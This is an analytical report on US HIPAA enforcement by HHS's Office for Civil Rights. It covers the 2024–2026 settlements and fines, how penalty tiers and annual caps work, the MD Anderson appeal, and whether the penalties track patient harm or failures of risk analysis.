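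The findings that led to the payments look much more traditional. HHS and Fisher list OCR's findings in eight of the ten cases of 2026, all but the access case and one against MMG Fusion, a software company. All eight involved an inadequate risk analysis, and none of the lists includes a failure to reduce risks the organization already knew about. So far, the change is clearer in the fixes OCR demands than in what it penalizes.

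OCR was already applying the stricter test in 2019, when it fined Jackson Health, a Miami hospital system, $2.15 million. Jackson had produced outside risk analyses for each year from 2014 to 2017, along with three earlier internal ones. According to Quarles, OCR found sections left blank, systems left out, and parts of the Security Rule wrongly marked as not applicable. It also found that threats rated high in 2014 were still rated high in 2015. Establishing such flaws takes much more work than showing that an organization has no proper analysis at all, which may be why the campaigns have mostly pursued the simpler finding.

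Late reporting could become another target. OCR first settled a case over late breach notification in January 2017, for $475,000. Fisher observes that it hasn't often raised the issue since, but it did in three of the eight cases from 2026. Lehigh Valley reported a February 2023 attack about three months later, in May, a delay Fisher considers far from the worst. Three cases may be a coincidence, but a missed 60-day deadline is about as easy to prove as an overdue copy of a medical record.

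### The Security Rule rewrite

HHS's December 2024 proposal would require all organizations covered by HIPAA to do much of what OCR now demands in settlements. They would have to keep an inventory of their technology, map how health information moves through it, and audit their compliance every year. They would also have to encrypt the information, with limited exceptions, and use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The proposal would largely end the choice that "addressable" safeguards now allow.

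OCR estimates that this would cost more than $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four, according to Sidley. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, Fierce Healthcare reports. But the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, the largest health data breach in US history, renewed calls to modernize the rule, according to *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

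The Biden administration wrote the proposal. In its first regulatory agenda, in August 2025, the Trump administration planned to finish the rule by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Health Data Rule Update Targeted for Finish in 2026* (2025). The next agenda moved the date to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions." The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalize at least part of the rule. The proposal would give organizations 240 days from publication to comply, so they would have until early 2028 even if HHS meets the July 2027 date.

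HHS could also start again with a new proposal, as a trade group for makers of electronic health record software wants. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association objects that the draft requires encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. It argues that this would leave organizations guessing what compliance means and make enforcement uneven. The group wants HHS to name a set of health industry practices that the department helped develop, though the main publications in that set date from 2023. Even a much more detailed rule might therefore not settle what an organization must do to comply.

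### What stayed the same across administrations

Each campaign has outlasted the administration that started it. The Right of Access Initiative began in President Trump's first term, grew quickly under President Biden, and continued after Trump returned to office. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, presented the Azul Vision case as proof of the Trump administration's commitment to patients' access to their records. The ransomware cases and the Risk Analysis Initiative began under Biden, and most of the numbered cases in each have come since Trump's return.

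The change of president in January 2025 didn't stop the announcements either. HHS announced six settlements and fines in the first half of that month, before the inauguration, and 13 more between the inauguration and August 18. OCR had resolved the first three of those 13 in December 2024, but the new administration chose to publicize them. The pace had slowed by 2026. Azul Vision's payment that August was only the ninth of the year, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Azul Vision Settles HIPAA Right of Access Case for $50,000*, and Lehigh Valley's in October was the tenth.

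## Do the penalties punish harm, missing documents or absent risk analysis?

The penalties mostly punish absent or inadequate risk analysis, but OCR usually discovers that failure only after an incident. In OCR's view, 14 of the 22 organizations that paid in 2024 had not analyzed their risks properly. Another six had kept people waiting too long for medical records. Harm to patients can start a case, but it had little visible effect on how much OCR charged.

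### Four things a penalty can punish

Suppose an intruder copies a thousand charts from a clinic's unpatched server. OCR could penalize the clinic on any of four grounds. The theft may have hurt patients, for example through fraud or humiliation. The clinic may lack a required document, such as a contract with a vendor. It may have analyzed where it kept its data and what threatened it badly, or not at all. Or it may have neglected a duty to particular people, for example by telling them about the theft months late.

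These reasons overlap, since a clinic that never analyzed its risks also has no document to show, but they lead to different predictions. If OCR punishes harm, penalties should be higher when patients suffer more. If it punishes missing documents, any document with the right title should end the violation. If it punishes poor analysis, a clinic with a bad analysis should be in violation until it produces a good one. And if it punishes a neglected duty to a patient, the violation should last from her request until she gets her records, even if the clinic's security is excellent.

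Settlements rarely show whether a penalty is for harm, missing documents or absent risk analysis, because the organization pays a single sum for all the alleged violations. Fines are more useful, since OCR sends a notice that explains how much it is charging for each violation and how it counted the violations.

### The 22 cases of 2024

HHS summarizes all 22 cases in the appendix to its report to Congress. The summaries describe 15 cases under the Security Rule, six about refused or late access to records, and one about an improper disclosure. The Security Rule cases brought in about $9.3 million, or 93% of the total, and the access cases brought in $645,200.

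The disclosure case involved one of the clearest wrongs to a single person. A patient asked Holy Redeemer Hospital, in Pennsylvania, to send one test result to a prospective employer, and it sent her full record, including her surgical, gynecological and obstetric history. The hospital paid $35,581, the second-smallest payment on the list.

OCR faulted the risk analysis in 14 of the 15 Security Rule cases, and in five of them it cited nothing else. Shook, Hardy & Bacon also found that risk analysis failures were the most common violation, in 13 of 20 actions OCR announced since January 2024, though most of these are the same cases.

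HHS usually doesn't make clear whether an organization had no risk analysis or a poor one. It says plainly that Health Fitness did not perform one, but for the other 13 it uses phrases such as "failed to conduct a compliant risk analysis," which could describe either. The corrective action plans don't resolve this. Elgon, a billing and records vendor, had to "review and update" its analysis, which suggests that it had one. But Health Fitness also had to update its analysis every year, so it may have done one by the time it settled.

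Providence Medical Institute was the exception among the Security Rule cases. *HHS Imposes Civil Penalty Against Interstate Network of Medical Providers*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, reports that OCR's investigation revealed "unsupported and obsolete" operating systems, badly configured firewalls and staff who shared generic logins. But OCR made only two formal findings, that Providence had no contract with a vendor that handled patient information and that it hadn't properly limited who could get into its systems. The lack of a contract is the year's clearest example of a penalty for a missing document.

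OCR often cited other violations alongside the risk analysis. The table shows the main ones across all 22 cases.

| Finding | Cases | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs not reviewed | 6 | Cascade, Gulf Coast, Inmediata, Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota, USR Holdings, Warby Parker |
| Access not controlled | 4 | Gulf Coast, Heritage Valley, Providence, USR Holdings |
| Risks not reduced | 3 | Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota, Solara, Warby Parker |
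| Improper disclosure | 3 | Children's Hospital Colorado, Holy Redeemer, Inmediata |
| Late notice of a breach | 1 | Solara |

Several of these are failures of everyday security. An activity log records who opened which file and when, so an organization that never reads its logs may not notice an intruder for months. USR Holdings, a Florida company that supports health care providers, also lacked procedures for keeping backup copies, and attackers deleted patient information from its systems. If OCR was right about the facts, nine of the 14 organizations with a deficient risk analysis had at least one other violation, so most of them paid for more than poor paperwork.

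Late notice appears only once. Solara, a California company that provides supplies to people with diabetes, was slow to tell patients, HHS and the media about a phishing attack that affected 114,007 people. It then sent 1,531 of the notices to the wrong addresses. Solara paid $3 million, the largest payment of the year, but one case can't show whether the lateness raised the amount. OCR doesn't always cite late notice when it arguably could. For example, HHS's summary doesn't list Inmediata's delay in notifying patients as a violation.

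### How OCR added up two fines

Children's Hospital Colorado had risk analyses and gave them to OCR, so its case is a good test of whether having the document is enough. In 2017 the hospital reported that someone had gotten into a physician's email account. Its help desk had turned off two-factor authentication for the account and failed to turn it back on. In 2020 intruders got into three more accounts, partly because two employees approved login requests they hadn't made.

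In June 2018 OCR told the hospital that its analyses were not accurate and thorough, because they left out some of the places and systems that held patient information. OCR gave it technical assistance the next day. The hospital later hired an outside firm, whose analysis of February 5, 2021 satisfied OCR. HHS's published notice lists February 4 as the last day of the violation. OCR therefore counted the violation as continuing until the hospital had an adequate analysis, even though the hospital had documents all along.

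OCR charged the hospital $1,379 for each day it lacked an adequate risk analysis, up to $100,000 per calendar year. That came to $348,265 over four calendar years. OCR applied the same rate to each of the 10,840 people whose information was exposed in 2020, which came to $14.9 million. Because all of the exposure took place within one year, the annual limit reduced that charge to $100,000. The hospital paid about three and a half times as much for the inadequate analysis as for the disclosure. Under these limits, an omission that lasts several years costs more than a disclosure that lasts a week, almost regardless of how many people the disclosure affects.

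The remaining $100,000 was for failing to train staff in the privacy rules. The hospital admitted it hadn't trained 6,666 people over six years, more than half of them nursing students. It fixed this in November 2018, well before the second breach, and OCR didn't claim that the lack of training had caused either breach.

OCR had no evidence that the violations had harmed anyone, and it did not raise the fine for harm. It also declined to lower the fine for lack of harm, reasoning that the hospital had done nothing to bring about this "good fortune."

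OCR reasoned the same way about Warby Parker, where it again found no evidence of harm. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024) contains no charge for disclosure at all, although the intruders' access affected 197,986 people. OCR instead charged $100,000 for each calendar year in which each failure continued:

- $700,000 for the risk analysis, which the company still hadn't done adequately by September 2024
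- $500,000 for not reducing its risks to a reasonable level until July 2022
- $300,000 for not having procedures to review its logs until May 2020

More than half of this fine was for practical security failures that the company had already corrected, so OCR does not penalize only a missing risk analysis. In both cases, though, OCR measured how long the organization had neglected a duty, and harm to the people whose records were involved made little or no difference to the penalty.

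Neither fine shows what OCR does when it knows that someone misused the data, but the Gulf Coast Pain Consultants case comes closer. A former contractor entered the practice's records system three times and used what he found to submit around 6,500 fraudulent Medicare claims, according to TechTarget's *OCR issues $1.19M HIPAA penalty against Florida provider*. OCR cited four violations. Two were the lack of procedures for changing people's access to its systems and for ending it when they left, which was the weakness he had used. The other two were the missing risk analysis and the failure to review its logs. The violations match the harm fairly well, but all four concern the practice's own procedures, and HHS's summary for Congress doesn't mention the fraud.

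### Patients kept waiting, and organizations already warned

The six access cases involved no hacking, and HHS's summaries mention no medical harm from the delays. The organizations were penalized for the delays, which ranged from nearly seven months to about three years. American Medical Response, an ambulance company, took 121 days to answer a woman's first request and then wanted payment before it would send anything. At least five of the six organizations produced all the records, or tried to, only after someone complained to OCR. These penalties enforce a duty to a particular person, and the complaint often got that person the records long before the organization paid the penalty.

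OCR also seems more willing or able to penalize access failures than improper disclosures. Among the complaints it resolved in 2024, HHS counted 660 that alleged an improper use or disclosure and 541 about access. Six of the access complaints led to a payment. Only two complaints, those against Holy Redeemer and Inmediata, led to a payment with a disclosure finding. An access complaint was therefore nearly four times as likely to lead to a payment, although the numbers are too small for a precise comparison. The difference may be because a disclosure case can require evidence about who saw what and whether the rules allowed it, while an access case may need only the dates of the request and the response.

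Gums Dental Care and Oregon Health and Science University are harder to classify, because OCR had warned both before it penalized them. Gums made no attempt to provide the records until May 2022, about three years after the patient's first request and two months after OCR had proposed a $70,000 fine. The university supplied part of a patient's records in April 2019 and the rest in August 2021, 28 months after the first request and nearly a year after OCR's letter. (HHS's summary gives 16 months, which doesn't match its own dates.)

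OCR may have fined these two organizations for making patients wait, for ignoring OCR, or for both, and the summaries don't show which. Organizations can have to pay without being warned first, since HHS mentions no earlier warning in the other four access cases. But an organization that has been warned can't claim it didn't know the rule.

Children's Hospital Colorado was a first-time offender, but it had also been warned. Because of the six-year limit, OCR counted the days without an adequate risk analysis from June 11, 2018, eight days before it told the hospital about the problem. The hospital therefore knew its analysis was inadequate for all but about the first week of the penalized period. OCR still classified the violation as "reasonable cause," a category that excludes willful neglect.

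### What Lehigh Valley paid for

Lehigh Valley Health Network paid both patients and OCR over the same attack, so its case makes it unusually easy to distinguish payment for injury from payment for breaking rules. On February 6, 2023, the network detected ransomware in the systems of a Pennsylvania physician practice it had acquired. The practice stored clinical photographs of cancer patients receiving radiation treatment. A criminal group called BlackCat demanded a ransom and began publishing pictures of breast cancer patients, naked from the waist up, to force the network to pay. The network refused, and BlackCat leaked the stolen data.

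A patient sued that March on behalf of everyone affected. She alleged that the network's security was inadequate, that patients often hadn't known about the photographs, and that the network had put its finances ahead of its patients when it let the hackers publish the images. The network denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for $65 million to avoid a jury trial.

The settlement divided the money by what had happened to each person, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Lehigh Valley Health Network Data Breach Lawsuit Settled for $65 Million*. It set aside 80% for patients whose nude photographs the hackers had published, who could expect $70,000 to $80,000 each. Patients with other published photographs could expect $7,500, and people whose other information had appeared online could expect $1,000. Everyone affected, about 134,000 people, was due roughly $50. The same security failures affected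 them all, but a patient whose nude photograph appeared online could expect about 1,500 times as much as someone whose data the hackers had merely taken. The money was therefore mostly for injury, although the total also reflects what each side feared from a trial. The lawyers' share was about a third.

OCR settled in October 2026 for $800,000, or about $6 per person affected, none of which goes to patients. Fisher lists five findings: no risk analysis, no regular review of system activity, an impermissible disclosure, late notice to patients and late notice to OCR. The report to OCR came 98 days after the network detected the attack, 38 days past the limit. Only the disclosure finding directly concerns the theft. Fisher also observes that OCR's agreement mentions stolen information on the dark web but omits the photographs, which mattered most to the patients.

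OCR didn't itemize the $800,000, so nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of it was for the disclosure. Its method in the Colorado case suggests that, at the same level of blame, it could have fined at most about $100,000 for a disclosure within a single year, whether the hackers had published nude photographs or billing addresses. Fisher wonders whether OCR asked for less because patients had already won so much. That's possible, but OCR hasn't explained the amount.

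BayCare Health System, in Florida, had paid OCR the same amount in May 2025, in a case that began when one patient complained in 2018 that a stranger had photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through her file. OCR traced the access to the login of a former non-clinical employee at a physician's practice that could use BayCare's records system, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *$800,000 HIPAA settlement* (2025). If OCR set its settlements mainly by the injury to patients, these two cases probably wouldn't have settled for the same amount.

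BayCare is also an exception because OCR didn't fault its risk analysis. OCR cited poor procedures for authorizing access, a failure to reduce risks and a failure to review logs, according to *HHS OCR Settles HIPAA Security Rule Investigation* (2025). A week earlier, National Law Review's *2025 Enforcement Trends* (2025) had reported a failed risk analysis in all ten of the settlements it counted that year, over incidents as different as ransomware, phishing and an unsecured server. At least half of those ten were 2024 cases that OCR announced late, so they add less evidence than they seem to. OCR can clearly reach an expensive settlement without finding a deficient risk analysis, but it rarely has.

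### Does OCR really punish absent analysis?

One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that nobody paid in 2024 just for lacking a risk analysis. All 15 Security Rule cases began with an incident. OCR's audits have led to almost no formal reviews, so a hospital with no analysis and no breach has had little risk of a penalty. In practice, OCR penalizes organizations that suffer an incident and then can't produce a good analysis.

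An incident isn't the same as an injury, as the Colorado and Warby Parker cases show. But the scale of a breach affects how HHS presents a case. In March 2026, HHS announced a settlement with the software company MMG Fusion under a headline about a breach affecting 15 million people, and in the line below identified it as the 12th case in the Risk Analysis Initiative (HHS, 2026).

A bigger problem is that the published cases leave out everyone who didn't pay. In 2024 about 657 compliance reviews ended with corrective action and no payment, and HHS doesn't publish what OCR found in each of them. If nine in ten of those organizations also lacked an adequate risk analysis, a typical group of 15 would include 13 or 14 without one, so finding 14 among the Security Rule cases would be no evidence of why OCR chose them. If only half lacked one, a typical group would include seven or eight, and 14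 would be striking. The published record doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Some organizations may also have had their cases closed without payment because they had a good analysis, and they wouldn't appear on HHS's list.

How easy a violation is to prove also matters. An investigator can ask for the risk analysis, read it and check whether it covers every system. Deciding whether a firewall was reasonable for a clinic of a certain size takes more expertise and leaves more room for argument. OCR's stated aims for the Risk Analysis Initiative, as quoted by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, included "to increase the number of completed investigations." An office with too few investigators would sensibly pick the violation it can prove fastest, even if it considered other failures more serious.

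OCR also defends the choice on principle. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* quotes OCR's director, Paula Stannard, arguing that organizations can't protect health information if they haven't identified the risks to it. That argument is reasonable and compatible with the more practical motive. If OCR has both motives, the number of findings doesn't show how much each influenced the choice.

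The settlements are weak evidence about what went wrong, since the organizations admit nothing. In 2024, all five cases in which OCR cited only the risk analysis were settlements, while each of the four Security Rule fines involved at least two violations. The settled cases may have been simpler, or, to get an agreement, OCR may have listed only the failure that was easiest to prove. All four organizations fined under the Security Rule gave up their right to a hearing, so no judge reviewed any of the year's 14 findings about risk analysis.

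## What decides the size of a penalty, and what happens when one is contested?

The size of a fine depends mostly on how much blame OCR assigns, how many separate duties the organization broke, and how many calendar years each failure lasted. The number of people affected matters little. Organizations rarely contest fines, but the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center did, and a federal appeals court threw out its $4.3 million penalty in 2021. A 2024 Supreme Court decision raised the question of whether OCR can impose fines without a jury.

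### The formula

The HITECH Act sorts violations into four tiers by culpability. In the lowest, the organization didn't know about the violation and couldn't have known with reasonable diligence. The next, "reasonable cause," covers an organization that knew or should have known but wasn't willfully neglectful. eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* splits willful neglect into the top two tiers, based on whether the organization fixed the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known.

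Each tier has a range of penalties per violation and a yearly cap on total penalties for violations of the same requirement. The table gives the 2026 figures from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). The last column shows the lower caps that OCR applies in practice.

| Level of blame | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Official yearly cap | Yearly cap OCR applies, before inflation |
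|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected in 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

These amounts took effect on January 28, 2026, and will stay in force longer than usual. In April the White House budget office canceled the next adjustment because a government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the inflation data, according to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

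The table has two sets of caps because HHS changed its reading of the HITECH Act. In 2009 it decided that the Act's penalty provisions conflicted, and it applied the highest cap, $1.5 million, to all four tiers. Some commenters objected that this made the lower caps meaningless, but HHS kept its reading in 2013. In April 2019, HHS's *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* announced that, on the "better reading" of the Act, each tier has its own cap. This change lowered the cap for violations due to reasonable cause by 93%.

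HHS said it expected to rewrite the regulation to match the lower caps, but in August 2026 the regulation still had the $1.5 million cap for every tier. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) calls it curious that the new inflation table omits the lower caps too. The 2019 notice states that it creates no legal rights, so an organization trying to hold OCR to the lower caps would have to rely on the Act.

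OCR can't fine an organization for a violation that wasn't due to willful neglect if the organization corrected it within 30 days, or within a longer period that OCR allows. The 30 days start when the organization should have known about the violation, so a clinic that has never analyzed its risks has probably missed the deadline long before an attack. OCR can also waive all or part of a fine that would be excessive for the violation.

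### A failure that lasted seven calendar years

Warby Parker's fine for lacking an adequate risk analysis shows how the formula works. The regulation treats each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation. OCR classified the failure as reasonable cause and charged the minimum for that tier, then $1,424. It counted back six years, to October 2018.

| Calendar year | Days counted | At $1,424 a day | Charged |
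|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 90 | $128,160 | $100,000 |
| 2019 | 365 | $519,760 | $100,000 |
| 2020 | 366 | $521,184 | $100,000 |
| 2021 | 365 | $519,760 | $100,000 |
| 2022 | 365 | $519,760 | $100,000 |
| 2023 | 365 | $519,760 | $100,000 |
| 2024 | 275 | $391,600 | $100,000 |
| Total | 2,191 | $3,119,984 | $700,000 |

At that rate, a failure reaches the yearly cap on its 71st day, and further days that year add nothing to the penalty. OCR adjusted the daily rate for inflation but left the cap at $100,000, so the 2026 increase only makes a failure reach the cap earlier, on day 69.

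OCR did the same for Warby Parker's two other failures, which it counted over five and three calendar years. Without the caps, the total penalty for all three failures would have been $5.9 million instead of $1.5 million. Before 2019, the company could have owed the full $5.9 million, because no single year's charge for any of the failures came near the old annual cap of $1.5 million.

The choice of tier matters even more. If the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) had called all three failures uncorrected willful neglect, each of the 15 yearly charges would have been $1.5 million, for a total of $22.5 million. In its notice, OCR states that reasonable cause is the appropriate tier for each violation but doesn't explain why.

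### The factors OCR must weigh

The regulation also lists factors that can raise or lower a fine:

- how many people the violation affected and how long it lasted
- whether it caused physical, financial or reputational harm, or made it harder for someone to get health care
- the organization's history, including how it responded to earlier complaints and technical assistance
- its size and finances, including whether a fine would endanger its ability to provide care
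- anything else that "justice may require"

OCR considered each of these for Warby Parker and decided that none should change the fine. It noted that the breach, though large, wasn't among the biggest reported each year.

OCR reached the same result for Providence Medical Institute, the California physicians' group that ransomware hit three times. In HHS's *Providence Medical Institute Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024), OCR criticized the group for not changing compromised passwords after the first two attacks but credited it for later repairs. It decided that the factors for and against the group canceled each other out.

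Even if OCR had found serious harm in either case, it couldn't have raised the fine much. Every failure had already reached its yearly cap at the minimum rate, and OCR can move to a higher tier only if the organization was more to blame. For a failure that lasts more than about ten weeks in a year, the factors can in practice only lower the fine.

Providence did get a reduction, but under a separate law that requires OCR to consider "recognized security practices" that an organization has had in place for the previous 12 months. OCR asked Providence for evidence in August 2021, accepted what it sent that October, and cut the fine by 20%, from $300,000 to $240,000. The attacks happened in early 2018, so the discount seems to have rewarded security that Providence had years later. Warby Parker also asked for credit, but OCR decided the company hadn't shown that it was following such practices.

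### What organizations actually paid

The 22 payments in 2024 had a median of about $214,000 and a mean of about $452,000. The mean is much higher because Solara, Warby Parker and Gulf Coast together paid 57% of the total.

These figures count Cascade Eye and Skin Centers at $250,000 because the $2.5 million in HHS's appendix doesn't match HHS's own totals. Using the appendix figure would give a mean of about $554,000.

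Thirteen of the Security Rule cases state both how many people were affected and how much the organization paid. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that larger breaches always led to larger payments. The Cascade error would double it to about 0.4. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the extreme cases are hard to reconcile with a strong one. The table also includes MMG Fusion, which settled in 2026.

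| Organization | People affected | Paid | Paid per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMG Fusion | 15 million | $10,000 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Inmediata | 1,565,338 | $250,000 | 16 cents |
| Northeast Surgical Group | 15,298 | $10,000 | 65 cents |
| Solara | 114,007 | $3,000,000 | $26 |
| USR Holdings | 2,903 | $337,750 | $116 |

MMG Fusion's payment was small at least partly because of its finances. The Maryland company makes software that medical practices use to communicate with patients. An intruder got into its systems in December 2020, and MMG didn't tell the practices. OCR began investigating in March 2023 after receiving a complaint about the unreported incident and patient information on the dark web. It found an impermissible disclosure, a missing or inadequate risk analysis and a failure to notify. HHS says OCR considered MMG's financial condition in reaching the settlement,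 but doesn't say how much OCR would otherwise have asked for.

HHS doesn't explain how OCR arrived at $250,000 for Inmediata. The company's settlement with 33 states is an obvious possible reason, but HHS gives it only as the reason for not requiring a corrective action plan.

The number of findings predicts the payment much better than the number of people affected does. In 2024, five organizations settled Security Rule cases in which OCR cited only the risk analysis, and they paid between $10,000 and $227,816. The other ten organizations had at least two findings each, and each paid more than any of the five. The median payment was $90,000 for the five and about $524,000 for the ten.

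This fits the formula, which caps each type of violation separately. Health Fitness paid the most of the five, which also fits, because its case took by far the longest and a longer failure can mean more yearly charges. But the findings in a settlement are negotiable, and OCR may have listed fewer for organizations it had already decided to treat leniently.

Solara's $3 million settlement is harder to explain. At the reasonable-cause level, the fines for its two security failures would total at most $1.4 million over seven calendar years, and its late notices would probably add a few hundred thousand dollars. Settlements are supposed to be lower than the possible fine, so OCR was probably prepared to allege willful neglect or had found violations that HHS's summary omits.

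Refusing to settle also seems expensive. The four Security Rule fines of 2024 had a median of about $869,000, compared with $250,000 for the 11 settlements. In Bradley's *Amy Leopard Quoted in Relias Media on OCR Announcing Penalty for HIPAA* (2025), Leopard, a health lawyer, notes that Warby Parker's fine exceeded recent settlements over large breaches by outsiders, which were often under $1 million. She attributes the fine to a failure to agree on terms. The comparison is rough because the organizations OCR fined may have had worse violations.

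### Corrective action plans

A settlement usually requires more than a payment. All of the 13 organizations that settled in 2024 except Inmediata also agreed to corrective action. Most of the security cases have terms much like the South Dakota practice's, including a new risk analysis and staff training.

Some plans also require work specific to the incident. Virtual Private Network Solutions, a data hosting company, had to reassess its 2021 breach and prove that it had told every affected client. MMG Fusion, which settled more than five years after it was attacked, has to do much the same, and OCR will monitor it for three years.

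HHS doesn't estimate the cost of carrying out a corrective action plan in its announcements or its report to Congress. The clients described in Mondaq had paid consultants hundreds of thousands of dollars for a risk analysis, but they were presumably large organizations, and a small practice would pay far less. Still, Northeast Surgical Group and MMG each paid OCR $10,000, and it's hard to see how either could do a thorough analysis, rewrite its policies and train its staff for less than that. For organizations like these, the plan is probably the larger part of the penalty.

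HHS's summaries of the nine fines from 2024 mention no corrective action plans. An organization that lets OCR fine it may therefore pay more but avoid years of supervision, although it still has to follow the rules.

### Contesting a fine within HHS

An organization that contests a penalty goes first to an administrative law judge in HHS and then to the department's appeals board. Gums Dental Care went to both, which delayed its fine by about two years but did not reduce it. OCR proposed $70,000 in March 2022, the judge imposed the same amount in September 2023, and the board upheld it in March 2024. Memorial Healthcare System, in Florida, did better by settling early. It requested a hearing after OCR proposed a fine in July 2024 for late access to records, then settled that December for $60,000, the lowest of that year's six payments in such cases.

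The MD Anderson case showed how little these hearings could cover. The judge refused to consider whether HHS's regulations matched the statute, or whether OCR had treated other organizations more leniently for the same conduct. The appeals board agreed that he had no power to consider either question. The hospital had to go to federal court to make those arguments. According to JD Supra, it was the first covered entity to take a HIPAA fine to a federal appeals court.

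### How MD Anderson won

The case began with three lost or stolen devices, all of which MD Anderson reported. In 2012 someone stole a faculty member's laptop, which had no encryption or password and held information about 29,021 people. During her evening commute that year, a trainee lost an unencrypted thumb drive with data on more than 2,000 people. In 2013 a visiting researcher misplaced another unencrypted thumb drive, with data on nearly 3,600.

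HHS fined the hospital $4,348,000, made up of $1,348,000 for failing to encrypt data between 2011 and 2013 and $1.5 million for improper disclosure in each of 2012 and 2013. After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it couldn't defend more than $450,000. That is close to the $500,000 that the lower annual caps would allow for three years of failing to encrypt data and two years of improper disclosure.

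The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the whole penalty in January 2021 in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*. Oldham (2021), writing for a unanimous panel of three judges, gave four independent reasons.

The first concerned encryption. The Security Rule requires organizations to implement "a mechanism" to encrypt health information. MD Anderson had a written policy requiring encryption on portable devices, gave employees an encryption tool and trained them to use it. HHS argued that three unencrypted devices proved these measures weren't enough. The court replied that the rule doesn't specify how well a mechanism must work or how strictly an organization must enforce it. On this reading, an organization can satisfy the encryption rule with a policy and a tool, even if some staff ignore them. The court attributed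 this to the rule's wording and said HHS could propose a stricter rule, which HHS did in its December 2024 overhaul.

HHS had also treated any loss of control over the data as a disclosure. The court held that disclosure means an affirmative act that makes information known to someone outside the organization. Under that definition, a hospital doesn't disclose a laptop's contents when a thief takes the laptop, though an employee who accidentally emails a chart to the wrong person does disclose it. HHS admitted that it couldn't prove anyone outside MD Anderson had received the data. When it objected that such proof would be hard to get, the court called this an argument for changing the regulation.

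Third, the court found that HHS had treated similar cases differently without giving a reason. A burglar had stolen a Cedars-Sinai employee's unencrypted laptop, which held data on more than 33,000 patients, and HHS had not penalized that hospital. HHS responded that it judges each case on its facts. Oldham wrote that if this were enough, an agency could "give free passes to its friends and hammer its enemies."

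The last reason was the amount. HHS had put the violations in the reasonable-cause tier, which the HITECH Act caps at $100,000 a year, but had used the $1.5 million cap. HHS also couldn't prove any of the four kinds of harm listed in its regulation. The administrative law judge had dismissed that point because the fine was a small fraction of the maximum under the incorrect cap.

The court didn't decide MD Anderson's main argument that HIPAA's penalties don't apply to state agencies because they aren't "persons" under the law. OCR has since fined a public university, Oregon Health and Science University, which waived its right to a hearing and so never tested that argument.

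### What changed after the ruling

The decision binds courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states, and OCR hasn't adopted the court's definition of disclosure elsewhere. OCR charged Children's Hospital Colorado with disclosure after intruders broke into email accounts, and it made the same finding against MMG Fusion, which was also the victim of an intrusion. A judge in Texas would probably reject both findings, because neither organization had sent the data to anyone.

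The law firm Alston & Bird read the decision as requiring HHS to consider what similar organizations had paid. But in its notices to Warby Parker and Providence, OCR didn't compare the proposed fines with anyone else's. It did discuss harm explicitly, possibly in response to the court.

The ruling probably had less effect on the size of settlements than the lower caps, which HHS had adopted almost two years earlier. Anthem's record $16 million settlement came before both, in 2018. Known payments fell by more than half in 2019, before the MD Anderson case was decided. Settlements start from the fine that OCR could impose, so lower caps should reduce them even when nobody goes to court.

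The court also didn't address the risk analysis requirement, which OCR can enforce without proving that anyone saw the data. That may have given OCR one more reason to prefer risk analysis findings.

### Could OCR lose the power to impose fines?

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission can't use its own judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in cases like those that common-law courts traditionally heard, and the Court found that these include cases seeking fines for fraud. It kept an exception for cases about "public rights," which Congress can let agencies decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the Court also left in place an older decision allowing agency fines for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules resembled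 a detailed building code and had no common-law equivalent.

OCR also imposes its fines through an agency process without a jury, and Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS names them among the penalties that *Jarkesy* may affect. Law360's *What 5th Circ.'s SEC Ruling Means for HHS Programs* (2022) made a similar argument about an earlier ruling in the same case. A hospital can give up its right to a jury as a condition of joining Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. HIPAA applies to providers whether or not they join a federal program, so the article considered its penalties easier to challenge.

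Two of the appellate rulings that the Congressional Research Service reviewed in September 2026 involved HHS, and they reached opposite results. None of the rulings concerned HIPAA. In *Sligo Creek Center v. HHS*, the Fourth Circuit upheld fines against nursing homes. It reasoned that Congress had created detailed new duties for homes that chose to join Medicare, and that HHS could enforce them even if no resident had been hurt. In *Texas Tobacco Barn v. HHS*, the Fifth Circuit rejected agency fines for selling unauthorized vapes. It compared the fines to old common-law actions over bad food and wine, and faulted HHS for not showing that such cases had historically been left to the executive and legislative branches.

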